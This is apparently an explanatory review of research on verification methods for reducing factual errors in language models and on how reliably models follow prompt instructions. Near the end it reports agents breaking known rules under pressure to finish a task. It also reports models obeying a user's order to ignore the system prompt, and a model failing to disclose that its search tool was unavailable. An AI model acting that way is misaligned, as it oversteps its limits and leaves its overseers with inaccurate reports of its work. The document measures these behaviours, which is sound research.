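A general request to check an answer has mixed results on reasoning tasks, as the earlier tests of self-review showed. *Chain-of-Verification*, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the check more specific. It has four steps:

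1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It writes short questions that test the separate claims in the draft.
3. It answers those questions without seeing the draft.
4. It compares the new answers with the draft and writes a revised version.

Suppose a user asks for politicians born in New York City, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. The second step produces the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" When the model is asked this separately, it may well answer "Chicago", and the revision removes her from the list. The model had learned her birthplace but did not use it while writing the list.

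The third step leaves out the draft because a model tends to write text consistent with its prompt. If the prompt already calls Clinton a New York-born politician, the model is more likely to repeat that claim than to recall the fact afresh. Models in the blind-spot experiments had a similar problem and often failed to correct errors in their own replies.

In the original tests, Dhuliawala and colleagues used Llama 65B, a model now long out of date. On list questions drawn from the Wikidata database, the average number of wrong entries per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, while the number of right entries fell from 0.59 to 0.38. The procedure made the lists much more reliable by shortening them, removing about eleven wrong entries for each right one it lost.

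The method can remove an error only if the model answers differently when asked about the fact directly. If the model has learned a false fact and repeats it when asked, the error stays. The extra questions also require several more calls to the model.

### Training a model to question its own answer

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained a model to follow a similar procedure. Their method, VeriFY, builds training examples from trivia questions. The model first drafts an answer. A stronger model writes a related question, such as a rephrasing of the original, and the first model answers it without seeing the draft. The first model then answers the original question again, with the related question and its answer in view. The training example ends with an answer if the two answers to the original question agree, and with an abstention if they conflict.

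Many of these examples contain false answers, which ordinary training would teach the model to reproduce. VeriFY therefore leaves the false passages in the text but excludes them from the training objective, so that the model learns to question and judge a wrong draft without learning to write it.

After training, the model writes all these steps itself in one continuous passage before its final reply. Unlike in Chain-of-Verification, the draft is in the model's context when it answers the checking question, so the training examples have to teach it to answer independently of the draft. VeriFY also abstains when the answers conflict, whereas Chain-of-Verification writes a revised answer.

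Altinisik and colleagues report that VeriFY reduced factual errors by 9.7% to 53.3% across several model families and sizes. Their detailed results on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, don't fit this range as either relative reductions or percentage points. Gemma-3-4B's errors fell from 42.8% to 10.4% of questions, a relative reduction of about 76%, which is above the range. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 14.8% to 9.7%, a drop of 5.1 points, which is below it. The published rates for each model are therefore a better guide. The next table shows results for Gemma-2-9B as percentages of all TriviaQA questions, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

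| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors removed per right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 | – |
| Training to abstain on questions it had got wrong | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 | 1.2 |
| Abstaining when several sampled answers disagree | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 3.6 |
| VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 | 5.2 |

VeriFY more than halved the errors and lost few right answers, but the share of right answers still fell in all eight models that Altinisik and colleagues tested on TriviaQA. The improvement came from better-chosen abstentions, as in the third row of the 100-question example. The trade-off was much worse for Llama-3.1-8B, with only about 1.2 errors removed for each right answer lost.

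Comparing sampled answers requires no training and came fairly close to VeriFY on Gemma-2-9B, but it needs several responses to every question. It worked badly on some other models. Qwen2.5-3B's share of correct answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8%, apparently because the model could not reliably judge whether its samples agreed. Altinisik and colleagues did not compare VeriFY with Chain-of-Verification, so the advantage of training a model to follow the procedure over prompting it to do so remains unmeasured.

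The learned caution partly carried over to other questions. On HotpotQA, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 44.2% to 54.3%, but it declined about 18% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

The abstention training did not carry over between model families. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 28% of TriviaQA questions after training on its own drafts, but on only 0.3% after training on examples built from Gemma-2-9B's drafts. Qwen apparently learned very little about its own errors from examples that showed where Gemma was likely to be wrong.

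## How much does checking against sources reduce factual errors?

A system that checks against sources searches for evidence outside the model, such as web pages or a company's documents, and compares the answer with it. The search can supply facts that the model never learned, which a prompt can't do. The benefit depends on whether the search finds the right source and whether the system interprets it correctly.

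### Checking a draft claim by claim

*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems in which models run their own searches, describes the usual sequence:

1. The model writes a draft answer.
2. It splits the draft into separate factual claims.
3. It searches for evidence on each claim.
4. It compares each claim with the evidence, revises the draft and adds citations.

Chain-of-Verification follows a similar order, but in its original form the model answers the checking questions from memory.

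The third and fourth steps need a rule for what counts as support. The prompts in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) use three verdicts. A claim is *supported* if the search results back all of it and contradict none of it. It is *contradicted* if any result contradicts part of it, and *inconclusive* if part of it can't be verified or the results conflict with each other. Opinions and advice don't count as claims.

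Suppose a model writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. She rehearsed her Nobel lecture in front of her students."

| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | A biography that agrees | Supported | Keep |
| Curie was born in 1867 | The same biography | Supported | Keep |
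| Curie won the physics prize in 1903 | The Nobel Prize website | Supported | Keep |
| Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910 | The Nobel Prize website, which gives 1911 | Contradicted | Change to 1911 |
| Curie rehearsed her lecture in front of her students | Nothing relevant | Inconclusive | Delete |

Before the check, the sources support three of the five claims, or 60%. Afterwards they support all four that remain, or 100%. Deleting the claim about the chemistry prize instead of correcting its date would also give 100%, but would leave only three claims. As with abstention, the percentage means little without the number of correct claims that remain. The sentence that the check did delete might have been true, since a failed search doesn't show that a claim is false.

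Checking also roughly doubles the delay, according to *SoK*, because the model has to finish a whole draft before the check can start.

### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of handling an unsupported claim. They used RAGTruth, a set of model answers based on supplied documents. People had marked the unsupported passages in the answers. A detector flagged 916 answers as probably faulty, and a program split them into 7,926 claims. A second model, the verifier, estimated the probability that the document supported each claim. Claims with an estimate below 50% went to repair.

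One answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The document mentioned the possible prison term but gave no arrest date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while replacement and rewriting kept the correct half. Replacement substituted the matching sentence from the document, and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

Three language models then judged whether each full answer still contained anything unsupported. Some of the percentages below come from adding or subtracting the published differences.

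| Treatment | Claims kept | Faulty answers, Qwen judge | Faulty answers, Llama judge | Faulty answers, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace, or else delete | 71.6% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite, or else replace or delete | 79.3% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the treatments in the same order, with deletion leaving the fewest faulty answers and the least content. Their percentages are unreliable, however, because before any repair they flagged as faulty between 74% and 98% of the answers that people had marked as clean.

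Keeping more text is not always better. In one case, the replacement step swapped a claim about a restaurant's classy ambience for a sentence about its "scattered and overwhelming" menu, and this counted as retained content.

The human annotations give a firmer estimate of what the check achieved. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to them.

| Human annotation | Verifier flagged it | Verifier passed it | Total |
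|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 1,035 | 171 | 1,206 |
| Supported | 1,549 | 4,166 | 5,715 |
| Total | 2,584 | 4,337 | 6,921 |

Before the check, 1,206 of 6,921 claims (17.4%) lacked support. If the system deleted every flagged claim, 171 of the remaining 4,337 (3.9%) would lack support. But the system would also delete 27% of the supported claims, or about three supported claims for every two unsupported ones.

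If the verifier flagged only claims with less than a 10% chance of support, the system would delete 1,098 good claims instead of 1,549, but leave 254 bad ones instead of 171. Which setting is better depends on the use, since a hospital might be more willing than a travel site to accept a shorter answer in exchange for fewer bad claims.

These figures cover only answers that the detector flagged. It missed 203 of the 943 faulty answers in the full test set, so those never went through the repair step.

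### Searching before or after the answer

A system can also search before the model writes anything and give it the results, which is called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). This can prevent errors that a later check would have to find, and it can supply facts that the draft would otherwise leave out. However, the first search can be based only on the question, while a check after the draft can search for each specific claim, such as the year of Curie's chemistry prize.

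As with other kinds of correction, a comparison shows how much checking itself helps only if both systems have the same sources and about the same number of attempts.

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested several of these arrangements on the same questions. The model reasoned step by step to an answer, then went through up to three rounds of searching Google, reading up to 400 characters from the top page, criticising its answer and revising it. The version without tools used the same prompt, but the model wrote the "evidence" itself. A separate method, ReAct, let the model search while it worked out its first answer.

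The table gives the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched a reference answer, on 500 questions from each benchmark. The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no search | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Critique without tools | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Critique with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| Most common of ten answers, no search | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |
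| Search while answering (ReAct) | 52.0 | 63.7 | 39.1 |
| ReAct, then critique with search | 60.4 | 75.5 | 37.9 |

Critique without tools raised the first answer's score by an average of 1.5 points, and critique with search raised it by 6.7. Both versions had the same prompt and the same limit on rounds, so the difference of about 5 points is a fair estimate of what the outside evidence contributed. The difference doesn't show that checking a draft is better than searching before writing it.

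Comparing the two ReAct rows is a closer test of that, because both systems could search. Adding the critique raised accuracy by 8.4 points on AmbigNQ and 11.8 on TriviaQA, and lowered it by 1.2 on HotpotQA, a difference of only six questions. But the critique also brought more searches and up to three new answers, so the gains didn't come from checking alone. On TriviaQA, much of the gain recovered accuracy lost in the first search, which had left ReAct 9.2 points below the model with no search.

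Choosing the most common of ten answers, without checking sources, scored 75.4% on TriviaQA, about the same as critique with search. On the other two benchmarks, this method scored well below critique with search.

CorrectBench, the 2025 comparison described earlier, also tested one method with and without tools. The method did better with tools, but much of that gain only offset the harm it did without them.

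### Models with and without web search

Most current chatbots can search the web while they answer. Comparing their answers with search on and off shows how much search helps overall, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of added knowledge from the effects of extra time and steps. It also doesn't test a separate check of the finished answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports average hallucination rates in two charts, one with browsing disabled and one with browsing enabled. Both charts cover LongFact, which tests long answers about concepts and objects, and FActScore, which tests biographies. Both benchmarks grade answers claim by claim. The table gives error rates in percent.

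| Model | Search | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | Off | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| o3 | On | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |

Search cut the error rate on biographies by about three quarters for both gpt-5-thinking and o3. On concepts, it cut the rate by about a third for gpt-5-thinking and a quarter for o3. Search probably helps more with biographies because they depend on dates and places that a model may never have learned. The choice of model mattered more than search, since gpt-5-thinking without search made fewer errors on all three tests than o3 with search.

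Error rates were higher in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and that 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. Responses from gpt-5-thinking averaged 7.2 correct claims, so the model made roughly one incorrect claim for every three responses, and most of these errors were minor.

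In other tests, search made almost no difference. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking questions, reports that GPT-5.4's factuality score rose by 0.006 with search and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 0.026. The gain on Google's FACTS benchmark, described earlier, was modest. In *WildSEEK*, GPT-5.4 retrieved the highest share of highly credible web sources and Gemini 3.1 the lowest. Search can reduce errors only when the model lacks the fact, searches for it and finds a reliable page.

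System cards for newer models measure factual errors in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It counts how often the new model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, but neither measure isolates the effect of search. Because OpenAI chose conversations with reported errors, the error rates should also be far higher than in normal use.

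Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on AA-Omniscience, a test run without search. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and abstentions count as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

The same card compares Fable 5.1 with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, where an error is a wrong final answer. The tools include code execution as well as web search, so a gain could come from better calculation. Search could also turn up the exam's own answers, so Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model look for transcripts in which Fable 5.1 had retrieved answers from such sources, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

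A test meant to change only the search setting can change other things too. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) ran five commercial models with and without their own search tools. Each model answered in one call without search, but three needed a second call with search to put the answer into the required format. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small, that call included neither the question nor the options. A lower score with search could therefore come from the second call. The prompt also told models to search only for current information or obscure facts, so the results may not apply to a system that searches every time.

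### Errors that survive the check

#### The search misses the source

A check can't use evidence that the search doesn't return, so the developer has to choose a rule for claims without evidence. In *CheckRLM* (2026), a system that checks the facts in a model's reasoning, the correction prompt tells the model to keep the original text if the retrieved documents contain nothing relevant. The invented sentence about Curie's rehearsal would therefore stay. A rule that deletes every claim without evidence would remove it, along with any true statement whose evidence the search missed.

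Searching in more places can help. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) points out that methods such as RARR often rely on a single search channel, so they can miss information that channel doesn't cover.

Splitting an answer into claims can also cause checking errors, because a claim may make little sense out of context. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, found that a search for a single function call from a piece of code could wrongly return "not found". Its judge therefore reads the whole response when checking code.

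Sometimes the search never runs, and the model may not say so. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Developers can log whether each search returned a result instead of relying on the model's account.

#### The source is false

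If a web page wrongly gives 1910 for Curie's chemistry prize, checking an answer against it won't catch the same error. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how readily models repeat false information from a source. They gave six small open models questions, each with five retrieved passages. They then found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked the question again.

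Among cases with a clear result, the models repeated the false value between 84% (Llama-3.1-8B) and 99% (the smallest Qwen model) of the time. This is partly what developers want, since RAG is meant to make a model follow its sources, but the same tendency leads it to follow bad sources too.

In 140 of its 420 clear cases, Qwen2.5-14B reported the source's false value but also gave the value it remembered and objected to the source, which is better than giving either value alone. It repeated the false value without comment in 224 cases and answered from memory in 56. The other five models gave both values and objected in six cases altogether. Stronger models may object more often, but these tests didn't include them.

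Qwen2.5-14B was more likely to accept a false date when the date was plausible. The model answered from memory in 8.5% of clear cases when the false date was two to five years off, compared with 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

#### The citation is real but wrong

A link to a real article can make a claim look checked when it isn't. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study in which Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on. The researchers compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, the main database of medical research. The share of problematic references was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

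Only 0.6% of the errors were invented references. In 77% of the errors, the reference had a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article. A reader who only checks that the link works would miss these mismatches.

Shin and colleagues also tested an automated check based on Chain-of-Verification on 270 references that experts had reviewed. It caught 60 of the 62 bad ones and wrongly flagged about 3 of the 208 good ones. At those rates, checking 1,000 references from GPT-5.5 would reduce the bad ones from 115 to about 4 and wrongly flag about 12 good ones. This is strong evidence that checking works for references, at least in cardiology, because the check runs on references the model has already written, without giving the model another attempt.

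A correct reference can still fail to support the sentence it follows. *SoK* describes how a model that must cite a source may attach irrelevant evidence to a claim just to meet the format. In the experiment with altered passages, the four larger models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of the answers they gave from memory, although the substitution had removed those answers from every passage.

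#### The judge is wrong

The system may find the right source, link to it correctly and still misjudge what it says. Abbas and colleagues tested a model trained to decide whether one text supports another. They gave it claims from Qwen2.5-7B, each with the passage it cited. The model's support scores were barely better than chance at distinguishing answers taken from the passage from answers taken from memory. On average, it gave higher scores to the answers from memory, even though the cited passages never contained the values those answers stated. Only 35 answers came from memory, but three other models of the same kind did no better in a wider test.

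Checking a reference against a database record is probably much easier than judging whether a passage supports a claim, which would explain why the medical check did so well. A single wrong date in an otherwise relevant passage is much easier to overlook than a mismatched title.

Like a revision step with a high harm rate, a verifier that wrongly flags many correct claims does more damage as models improve. The verifier that Mulakkayala and colleagues tested caught 86% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 27% of supported ones. A model that is wrong 4.5% of the time, as gpt-5-thinking was in ordinary use, would make 45 errors in 1,000 claims. If the verifier had the same rates on those claims, deleting every one it flagged would remove about 39 of the errors and about 259 of the 955 correct claims, or nearly seven correct claims for each error. With a verifier like this, a developer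 would do better to search again or ask a person about flagged claims than to delete them.

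## How reliably do models follow instructions in a prompt?

Many instructions are much easier to check than whether a source supports a claim, which takes interpretation. A program can count words or search for a banned letter and give the same result every time. Such programs can measure how often models follow instructions that are simple enough to test this way.

### Scoring instructions by program

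*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a short program can check. The 25 types of instruction include a minimum word count, a required keyword and a ban on commas.

The *strict* score applies the check to the raw answer. This can fail an answer for a trivial reason, such as when a model puts a required closing phrase in bold and the asterisks break the match. The *loose* score also accepts an answer that passes after the program removes the asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. But this can pass an answer that should fail, since one that is too long may meet the limit once its first line is removed.

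IFEval reports two pass rates: the *per-rule rate* is the share of instructions that the model followed, and the *all-rule rate* is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. On the strict score, GPT-4 had a per-rule rate of 83.6% and an all-rule rate of 76.9%. The gap is fairly small because each prompt contains few instructions. Users usually need the all-rule rate, since a summary of the right length is still unusable if it is in the wrong language.

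*DIAL* (2026), which tests a way of steering models, includes IFEval scores for five open models with and without the rules in the prompt. The models satisfied all the rules by chance in about 10% of cases when the prompt left them out, and in 62% to 83% of cases when it included them. Stating an instruction has a large effect, but even the best of these models broke at least one rule in about one prompt in six.

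### Why small failure rates add up

If a system prompt contains ten rules and a model follows each one 90% of the time, it will follow all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349), assuming failures are independent. This is the formula for all-k success, with rules in place of attempts.

| Per-rule rate | All of 3 rules hold | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
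| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To satisfy all ten rules 90% of the time, the model would have to keep each one about 99% of the time.

How often a model follows every rule in a prompt depends on how often it follows each rule and on whether its failures are independent. If a prompt has ten rules and the model follows each in 90% of its answers, the share of answers that follow all ten could still vary widely. It would be 90% if the same tenth of answers broke every rule, but zero if every answer broke exactly one.

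### One to twelve rules at once

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) measured both rates for 15 models. Each prompt asked for a short text that followed between one and twelve rules, drawn from 36 types. One example asks for an essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs and includes three given words. A program screened out combinations of rules that no text could satisfy, and other programs made about 370,000 checks on the answers.

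The table gives results for six of the models. The two rates are averages over prompts of all lengths.

| Model | Per-rule rate | All-rule rate | Rules at which all-rule success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.1% | 39.4% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% | 2 |
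| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 1 |

For 12 of the 15 models, the share of answers that followed every rule fell below half by the time the prompt had three rules. With eight rules, the average model followed each rule about 41% of the time but followed all eight in only 5.7% of its answers.

Adding rules also made models less likely to follow each one. GPT-5.5's per-rule compliance rate was 98.4% with one rule, 80.2% with eight and 53.0% with twelve. Across all the models, each added rule cut this rate to about 92% of its previous value.

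#### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva examined 601 pairs of rules to see whether models tended to break both rules in a pair at once. The average correlation was only 0.067, where 0 means no link and 1 means the two always fail together. The strongest links were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks both a sentence-count rule and a rule that the sentences' first letters must spell a given word. Developers therefore gain little by avoiding particular combinations of rules. The order of the rules in the prompt also made almost no difference.

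Multiplying the per-rule rates still underestimates how often a model follows every rule. With five rules, Claude 4.7 Opus followed each one 80.2% of the time, so it would have followed all five 33% of the time if failures were fully independent. It actually did so at least 50% of the time, since its all-rule rate fell below half only at six rules. Weak correlations between failures can add up over many pairs of rules, and some answers fail as a whole, for instance when the model runs out of tokens.

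#### Which rules fail

Models' compliance with rules about structure, such as an exact number of sentences, fell twice as fast as their compliance with rules about word choice. Across all prompts, they avoided a forbidden word 89.7% of the time but avoided repeating any word only 28.4% of the time.

Few businesses would ask for a text without repeated words, so developers with simpler rules may be able to use more of them. But simpler rules delayed the decline without preventing it. With one rule, models followed it 94% of the time in the easiest third of prompts and 44% of the time in the hardest third. With nine to twelve rules, models followed every rule only about 1.5% of the time in both groups.

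The scoring also had some problems. Models had to put the final text between special tags, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the programs graded the whole response, which could include the model's reasoning. Other answers passed without doing anything useful. For example, when a rule required blocks of code, 82.4% of the passing answers contained empty blocks.

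### Planning, self-correction and retries

Vasileva then tried three remedies, each on three models.

The first intervention was to have the model plan its answer before writing. The control had the same output budget but no planning instruction. Planning had almost no effect. With five rules, the fitted rate of following each rule was about 74% with planning and 75% without it. GPT-5.5's rate of following every rule fell below half at seven rules with planning and at eight without it. Two of the three models followed the planning instruction every time, so ignored instructions don't explain the result.

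The control was essential because a larger output budget alone raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's halfway point from three rules to five. If planning had been compared with the original test instead, that gain would have wrongly appeared to come from planning.

The other two remedies, self-correction and retrying, helped somewhat. In self-correction, the model received its own answer and revised it. In the retry test, it wrote five separate answers, and the prompt counted as passed if any of them followed every rule.

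| Remedy | Model | Gain in all-rule success | Gain expected from independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | Claude 4.7 Opus | 0.0 points | – |
| Self-correction | GPT-5.5 | 3.7 points | – |
| Self-correction | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.5 points | – |
| Five attempts | GPT-5.2 | up to 22 points | 53 points |
| Five attempts | Claude 4.6 Opus | up to 22 points | 54 points |
| Five attempts | Llama 4 Maverick | up to 24 points | 51 points |

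When self-correction or retries helped, each let a model take on one or two more rules before its rate of following all of them fell below half. The retry figures are a form of pass@5, so they assume that something can identify the passing answer.

Five attempts produced only about two fifths of the expected gain. The five answers to a prompt were almost always different, but the attempts tended to fail on the same prompts. Failures of repeated attempts at one prompt were therefore correlated, unlike failures of different rules within one answer, which were nearly independent.

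### Reminders and emphasis

Developers often put important rules in capitals or repeat them at the end of a prompt. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested both techniques on three models, using 90 IFEval prompts with extra tasks attached. The models followed 86% to 89% of the rules without extra tasks, but only 67% to 72% when they also had to solve five arithmetic problems. In another version, the prompt labelled the rule "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended with a reminder to follow it, and compliance was 90% to 100%.

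Much of that improvement may have come from giving the models less to do, because the version with the reminder also left out IFEval's original writing task. When the extra task was a trivia question, for example, their answers averaged 248 tokens instead of 558.

A second experiment tested the reminder separately by giving models one to five rules with and without that final sentence. On average, the reminder raised compliance with all the rules by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Each condition had only ten prompts, and results ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, so the small average gains could easily be noise.

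Formatting rules can also make a model less accurate at its main task. On single arithmetic problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 94.4% with no formatting rule to 83.3% with an emphasised one.

### System prompts in business tasks

These tests put the rules in the user's message. In *The Instruction Gap*, Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026) tested system prompts that gave 13 models roles such as IT support agent, with rules about scope, format, tone and procedure. Each model used supplied text to answer 600 business queries, and Claude Sonnet 4 counted the violations. The table shows the violations per query for five of the models, calculated from the published counts.

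| Model | Violations | Violations per query | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 660 | 1.1 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 731 | 1.2 | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 782 | 1.3 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,077 | 1.8 | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,330 | 2.2 | 76% |

These counts don't show how many answers followed every rule, because GPT-5's 660 violations could be spread over nearly all its answers or concentrated in a minority of them. Claude Sonnet 4 graded its own answers, which may have improved its ranking. Even so, the differences are large, and accuracy was a poor predictor of compliance. GPT-4.1-mini was almost as accurate as GPT-4.1 but had 38% more violations.

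Rules about manner may be harder to enforce than rules that a program can check by counting. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports two studies of an agent that helps people reflect, comparing its behaviour with its system prompts. The length of its replies changed in line with the prompt's limits. The share of turns in which it praised the user fell from 84% to 52% under a firmer instruction, but the participants had also changed. Another instruction, present in only one of the two prompts, made no difference. Scores on benchmarks such as IFEval may therefore overstate how well models follow a typical system prompt.

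### Rules in a long conversation

A model may follow a rule at first and break it later. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models as they investigated a simulated software failure. In the second turn, each model read a file with five prohibitions and three required actions. After 5 to 25 turns, it had to write a detailed report, which a program checked. The table gives the percentage of reports that followed five of the rules, with 30 conversations at each length.

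| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 | 60 | 27 | 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Never use "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with a set marker | 100 | 93 | 100 | 47 | 40 | 33 |

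Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while required actions persist. The ban on bullet points fits this well, but the ban on "however" barely faded, and Qwen usually left out the required marker from the start. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule throughout. In Mittal's tests, prohibitions were among the rules models followed best. A ban probably fades when it goes against a strong habit, such as using bullet points in a technical report.

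Models may also keep following a rule that requires an action because they can copy the action from their earlier replies, whereas a rule against bullet points gives them nothing to copy. The rules came from a file, so compliance might decline more slowly if the same rules were in a system prompt.

#### Repeating the rules

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral, but reports no experiment that tests this.

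Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested restatement. They gave each of seven models one rule to follow throughout the conversation and counted an answer as correct only if it followed the rule and did what the user asked. The average success rate barely fell, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate fell from 64% to 54%. In a separate test of six other models, compliance was still 90.3% after 50 turns.

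In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could state the rule correctly when asked, so forgetting was rarely the problem. The published recovery rates imply that restating the rule still fully corrected 49 of the 79. The researchers restated it only where the model had already failed, so any change to the conversation might have corrected some of those failures.

Adding a reminder of the rule before each reply recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. But when the user had changed a rule and the reminder still gave the old version, the models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases. Updating the reminder reduced this to zero.

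### When the user contradicts the system prompt

A system prompt should take precedence over a conflicting user request. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (Yeo and Kim, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 2,258 pairs of questions about images. Both questions in a pair had the same system prompt, but in one the user told the model to ignore the prompt's rule. GPT-5-Mini judged whether the answers complied.

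| Model | Followed the system prompt, no conflict | Followed it despite the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 30.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 52.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.9% | 8.4% |

When the user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, GPT-5.4's compliance barely changed, while Qwen3-VL-32B broke its system-prompt rule in most cases. Larger Qwen models did worse under conflict than smaller ones, and the 2-billion-parameter version complied 19.1% of the time. A model that gets better at following instructions may also follow a user's instruction to ignore the system prompt, unless its training teaches it which takes priority.

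Even the best models became less accurate when they complied with instructions. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the image questions was 75.7% with a default system prompt, 48.4% with an added rule and 36.9% when the user opposed that rule. A test that measured only compliance would miss this drop.

Milder pressure can instead improve compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a user replied to an agent's answer with "can you double-check that?" Answers that followed the rules stayed compliant 80% to 100% of the time, and agents often corrected answers that broke them. With GLM, however, compliant answers became less compliant and violations persisted.

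### Instructions to keep working

Developers often tell agents not to stop until a task is complete. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this instruction when the agent can't complete the task without breaking a rule. In one example, the agent has to make a payment that requires two signatures, but the payment tool shows only one. The correct response is to stop and report that the payment can't go ahead yet.

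Twelve open models attempted 97 such scenarios, in two variants each, with and without pressure to continue. The pressure came from instructions in the system prompt, a sentence in the user's request telling the agent to see the task through, and up to six automated messages telling the agent to continue when it stopped. In one version, the rule appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to, and in another, the user stated it in the request.

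| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure | Violations with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Models varied widely around these averages. When the rule was in a document, pressure raised gpt-oss-120b's violation rate from 64.9% to 89.7%, while GLM 5.3 broke the rule in only 1.0% of cases under pressure.

When agents under pressure broke a rule from a document, they had already displayed the relevant text in 98.3% of cases. In 87 of 98 sampled violations, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. The reason agents gave most often was the user's goal.

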